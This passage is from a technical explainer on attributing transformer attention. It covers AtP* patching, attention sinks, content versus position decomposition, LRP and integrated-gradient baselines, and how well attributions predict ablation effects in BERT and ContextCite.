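where $a_i$ is the whole row of weights for token $i$, and $a'_i$ is the row after the key is replaced. In the example above, the correction uses the full fall from 0.99 to 0.004. It also includes the rise in the other tokens' total weight from 0.01 to 0.996. The estimate can therefore be large even if the full stop has a value of zero, since its removal lets other tokens contribute more.

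In Pythia-12B, ordinary attribution patching missed many important keys and queries, and recomputing the softmax accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes. AtP\* also deals with a second kind of error, which arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates.

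AtP\* still treats the rest of the network as linear, so its estimate can be wrong when a change passes through a saturated softmax in a later layer. Kramár and colleagues recommend using AtP\* to select candidates and then testing them with real patching.

Patching can also give a sink no credit because the sink is the same in every text. If two prompts both start with a BOS token, $n'-n$ is zero at that token, so attribution patching and real patching both give BOS a score of zero, even if the model can't work without it. The first full stop in LLaMA2-7B would get almost no credit for the same reason. Replacing a sink's state with its mean over texts has the same limitation. To measure the influence of what a sink always supplies, researchers must compare it with something else, such as the state of an ordinary token.

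### Dividing a score between content and position

Attribution can also be applied to an attention score, to find out why a token draws attention. In GPT-2, each token enters the first layer as the sum of a content vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. Leaving out normalisation and biases, the product of the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ has four terms:

$$(W_Qe_i)\cdot(W_Ke_j) + (W_Qe_i)\cdot(W_Kp_j) + (W_Qp_i)\cdot(W_Ke_j) + (W_Qp_i)\cdot(W_Kp_j)$$

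Here is an invented example for a full stop in the middle of a text:

| Term | Attending token supplies | Full stop supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-content | Its identity | Its identity | 0.5 |
| Content-position | Its identity | Its index | 0.2 |
| Position-content | Its index | Its identity | 1.6 |
| Position-position | Its index | Its index | 0.7 |

The two terms that involve the full stop's identity add up to 2.1, and the two that involve its index add up to 0.9. These sums are meaningful only when compared with the same sums for other tokens, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. GPT-2's query bias adds two more terms, one for the full stop's identity and one for its index.

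Normalisation makes the four terms a less reliable guide to what would happen without one of the vectors, because removing one vector changes how much normalisation scales the other. Suppose a token's content and position vectors are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. If normalisation reduces the sum to length 1, the content part has length 0.6. Without the position vector, the content part would have length 1 after normalisation. For two such tokens, the position vectors therefore reduce the content-content term to 0.36 times what it would be without them, as well as adding terms of their own.

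Deeper layers mix content and position further. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* estimates the positional part after the first layer by passing the position vector alone through the feed-forward block and adding the result to the original vector. This would be exact only if the block were linear and the layer had no attention or normalisation. For the first token, the estimate had a median cosine similarity of 0.76 to the position vector's actual effect on the layer's output. Later tokens have no comparable value, because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens.

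Models with rotary encodings have no such terms, because the rotation acts on the whole query and key and changes how their contents match. The distance baseline that Ruscio and colleagues fitted to these models can serve instead:

$$s_{ij} = f(i-j)+\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the part that distance doesn't explain, and $f$ has a separate value for every distance. A straight line would not be enough, because rotary encodings produce a sum of waves. What the two tokens' indices explain beyond distance is then

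$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{distance and indices}} - R^2_{\text{distance}}$$

The largest value for any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. In Llama, the average was about 0.012 for both ordinary text and random tokens, so this effect does not depend on meaningful text.

The same baseline can help explain why one token draws attention. If a head's average score at a distance of 20 tokens is −1.5 and a full stop there gets 2.0, distance doesn't explain the difference of 3.5. Most of it probably comes from content, but some may come from an interaction between content and distance. Adding the indices as predictors may not settle this, because Ruscio and colleagues add them only as linear trends. A linear trend would be a poor fit for a single index with a very high score, such as a sink at index 0.

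Another approach assigns relevance to position directly. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier relevance methods for transformers ignore position encodings, and so lose some of the relevance that they are meant to conserve. For learned position vectors, they divide the relevance $R(z_i)$ of the summed vector entry by entry:

$$R(p_i) = p_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{p_i+e_i+\varepsilon}$$

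If one entry is 0.6 in the position vector and 0.2 in the content vector, and their sum has relevance 0.8, position receives 0.6 and content 0.2. If the content entry is −0.5 instead, the sum is only 0.1, and the same relevance is split into 4.8 for position and −4.0 for content. These amounts still add up to 0.8, but they are a poor measure of how much either one matters. For rotary encodings, Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This always gives position some credit, but the share is set by convention and doesn't measure what position does.

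### The baseline decides whether position gets credit

Integrated gradients can attribute the same prediction to content, position or both, depending on the baseline. Suppose a model's output is $f(e,p)=ep+p$, where $e$ and $p$ are now single numbers for content and position. With $e=2$ and $p=3$, the output is 9:

| Baseline | Credit for content | Credit for position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both set to zero | 3 | 6 | 9 |
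| Content set to zero, position kept | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Position set to zero, content kept | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the baseline sets both content and position to zero, they grow together along the path and share the credit for their product. Position gets no credit if the baseline keeps it, because it doesn't change along the path. In GPT-2, this happens when the baseline puts a padding token at the same index. A baseline for testing whether a full stop's index matters should keep the full stop and change its position vector.

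In a rotary model, integrated gradients over the token vectors attributes nothing to position, even with a zero baseline, because the rotation is not part of those vectors. This zero score is therefore no evidence that position doesn't matter. To measure position's influence, a researcher would have to include the token's index or rotation angle in the integration path.

### How well attributions predict ablation effects

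You and colleagues tested four attribution methods against ablation in versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For each text, they blocked attention to one token at a time, recorded how much the model's output changed, and correlated these changes with the attribution scores. SST consists of single sentences and IMDB of longer reviews:

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB |
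|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The best correlation, 0.52, accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the ablation effects. CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on SST, even though CP-LRP ignores how tokens affect the attention weights. You et al. attribute this to errors in the softmax rule, because skipping that rule improved agreement most in the middle and later layers.

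A low correlation with single-token ablation doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, however, because removing one of two redundant words may change little. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, from most to least relevant and in the opposite order. A good attribution should produce a large difference between the two orders. On IMDB, the difference was 3.14 when they ranked tokens by single-token ablation, 6.36 with AttnLRP and 6.75 with CP-LRP. Relevance propagation was therefore better than single-token ablation at finding sets of tokens that matter together.

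These results may not carry over to current language models, which are much larger and usually have a causal mask. The correlations also cover all tokens in a text, so a method could do well by scoring dozens of ordinary words correctly and still be completely wrong about a single sink, such as a full stop.

Some newer methods learn attributions from ablations. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sentences from a text and fits a linear model to the results:

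$$f(m) \approx b+\sum_j w_jm_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not, $b$ is a constant, and $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution. Learning to Attribute with Attention, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, uses ablations to learn how much to trust each attention head. It then scores new text from attention weights alone:

$$R_j = \sum_h \theta_h\,a_j^{(h)}$$

where $a_j^{(h)}$ is the attention to source $j$ in head $h$, and $\theta_h$ is the head's learned coefficient. A head that mostly attends to sinks can get a low coefficient. But if one head attends to a sink in some texts and retrieves facts in others, a single coefficient can't tell the two apart.

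ContextCite's linear model can misestimate the effect of removing a redundant source. Suppose two sentences contain the same access code, and the language model answers correctly if at least one is present. The output is 1 with either or both sentences and 0 with neither. A least-squares fit to these four cases gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. The fit predicts that removing one sentence will lower the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change as long as the other sentence remains. Two sinks that can replace each other would cause the same error.
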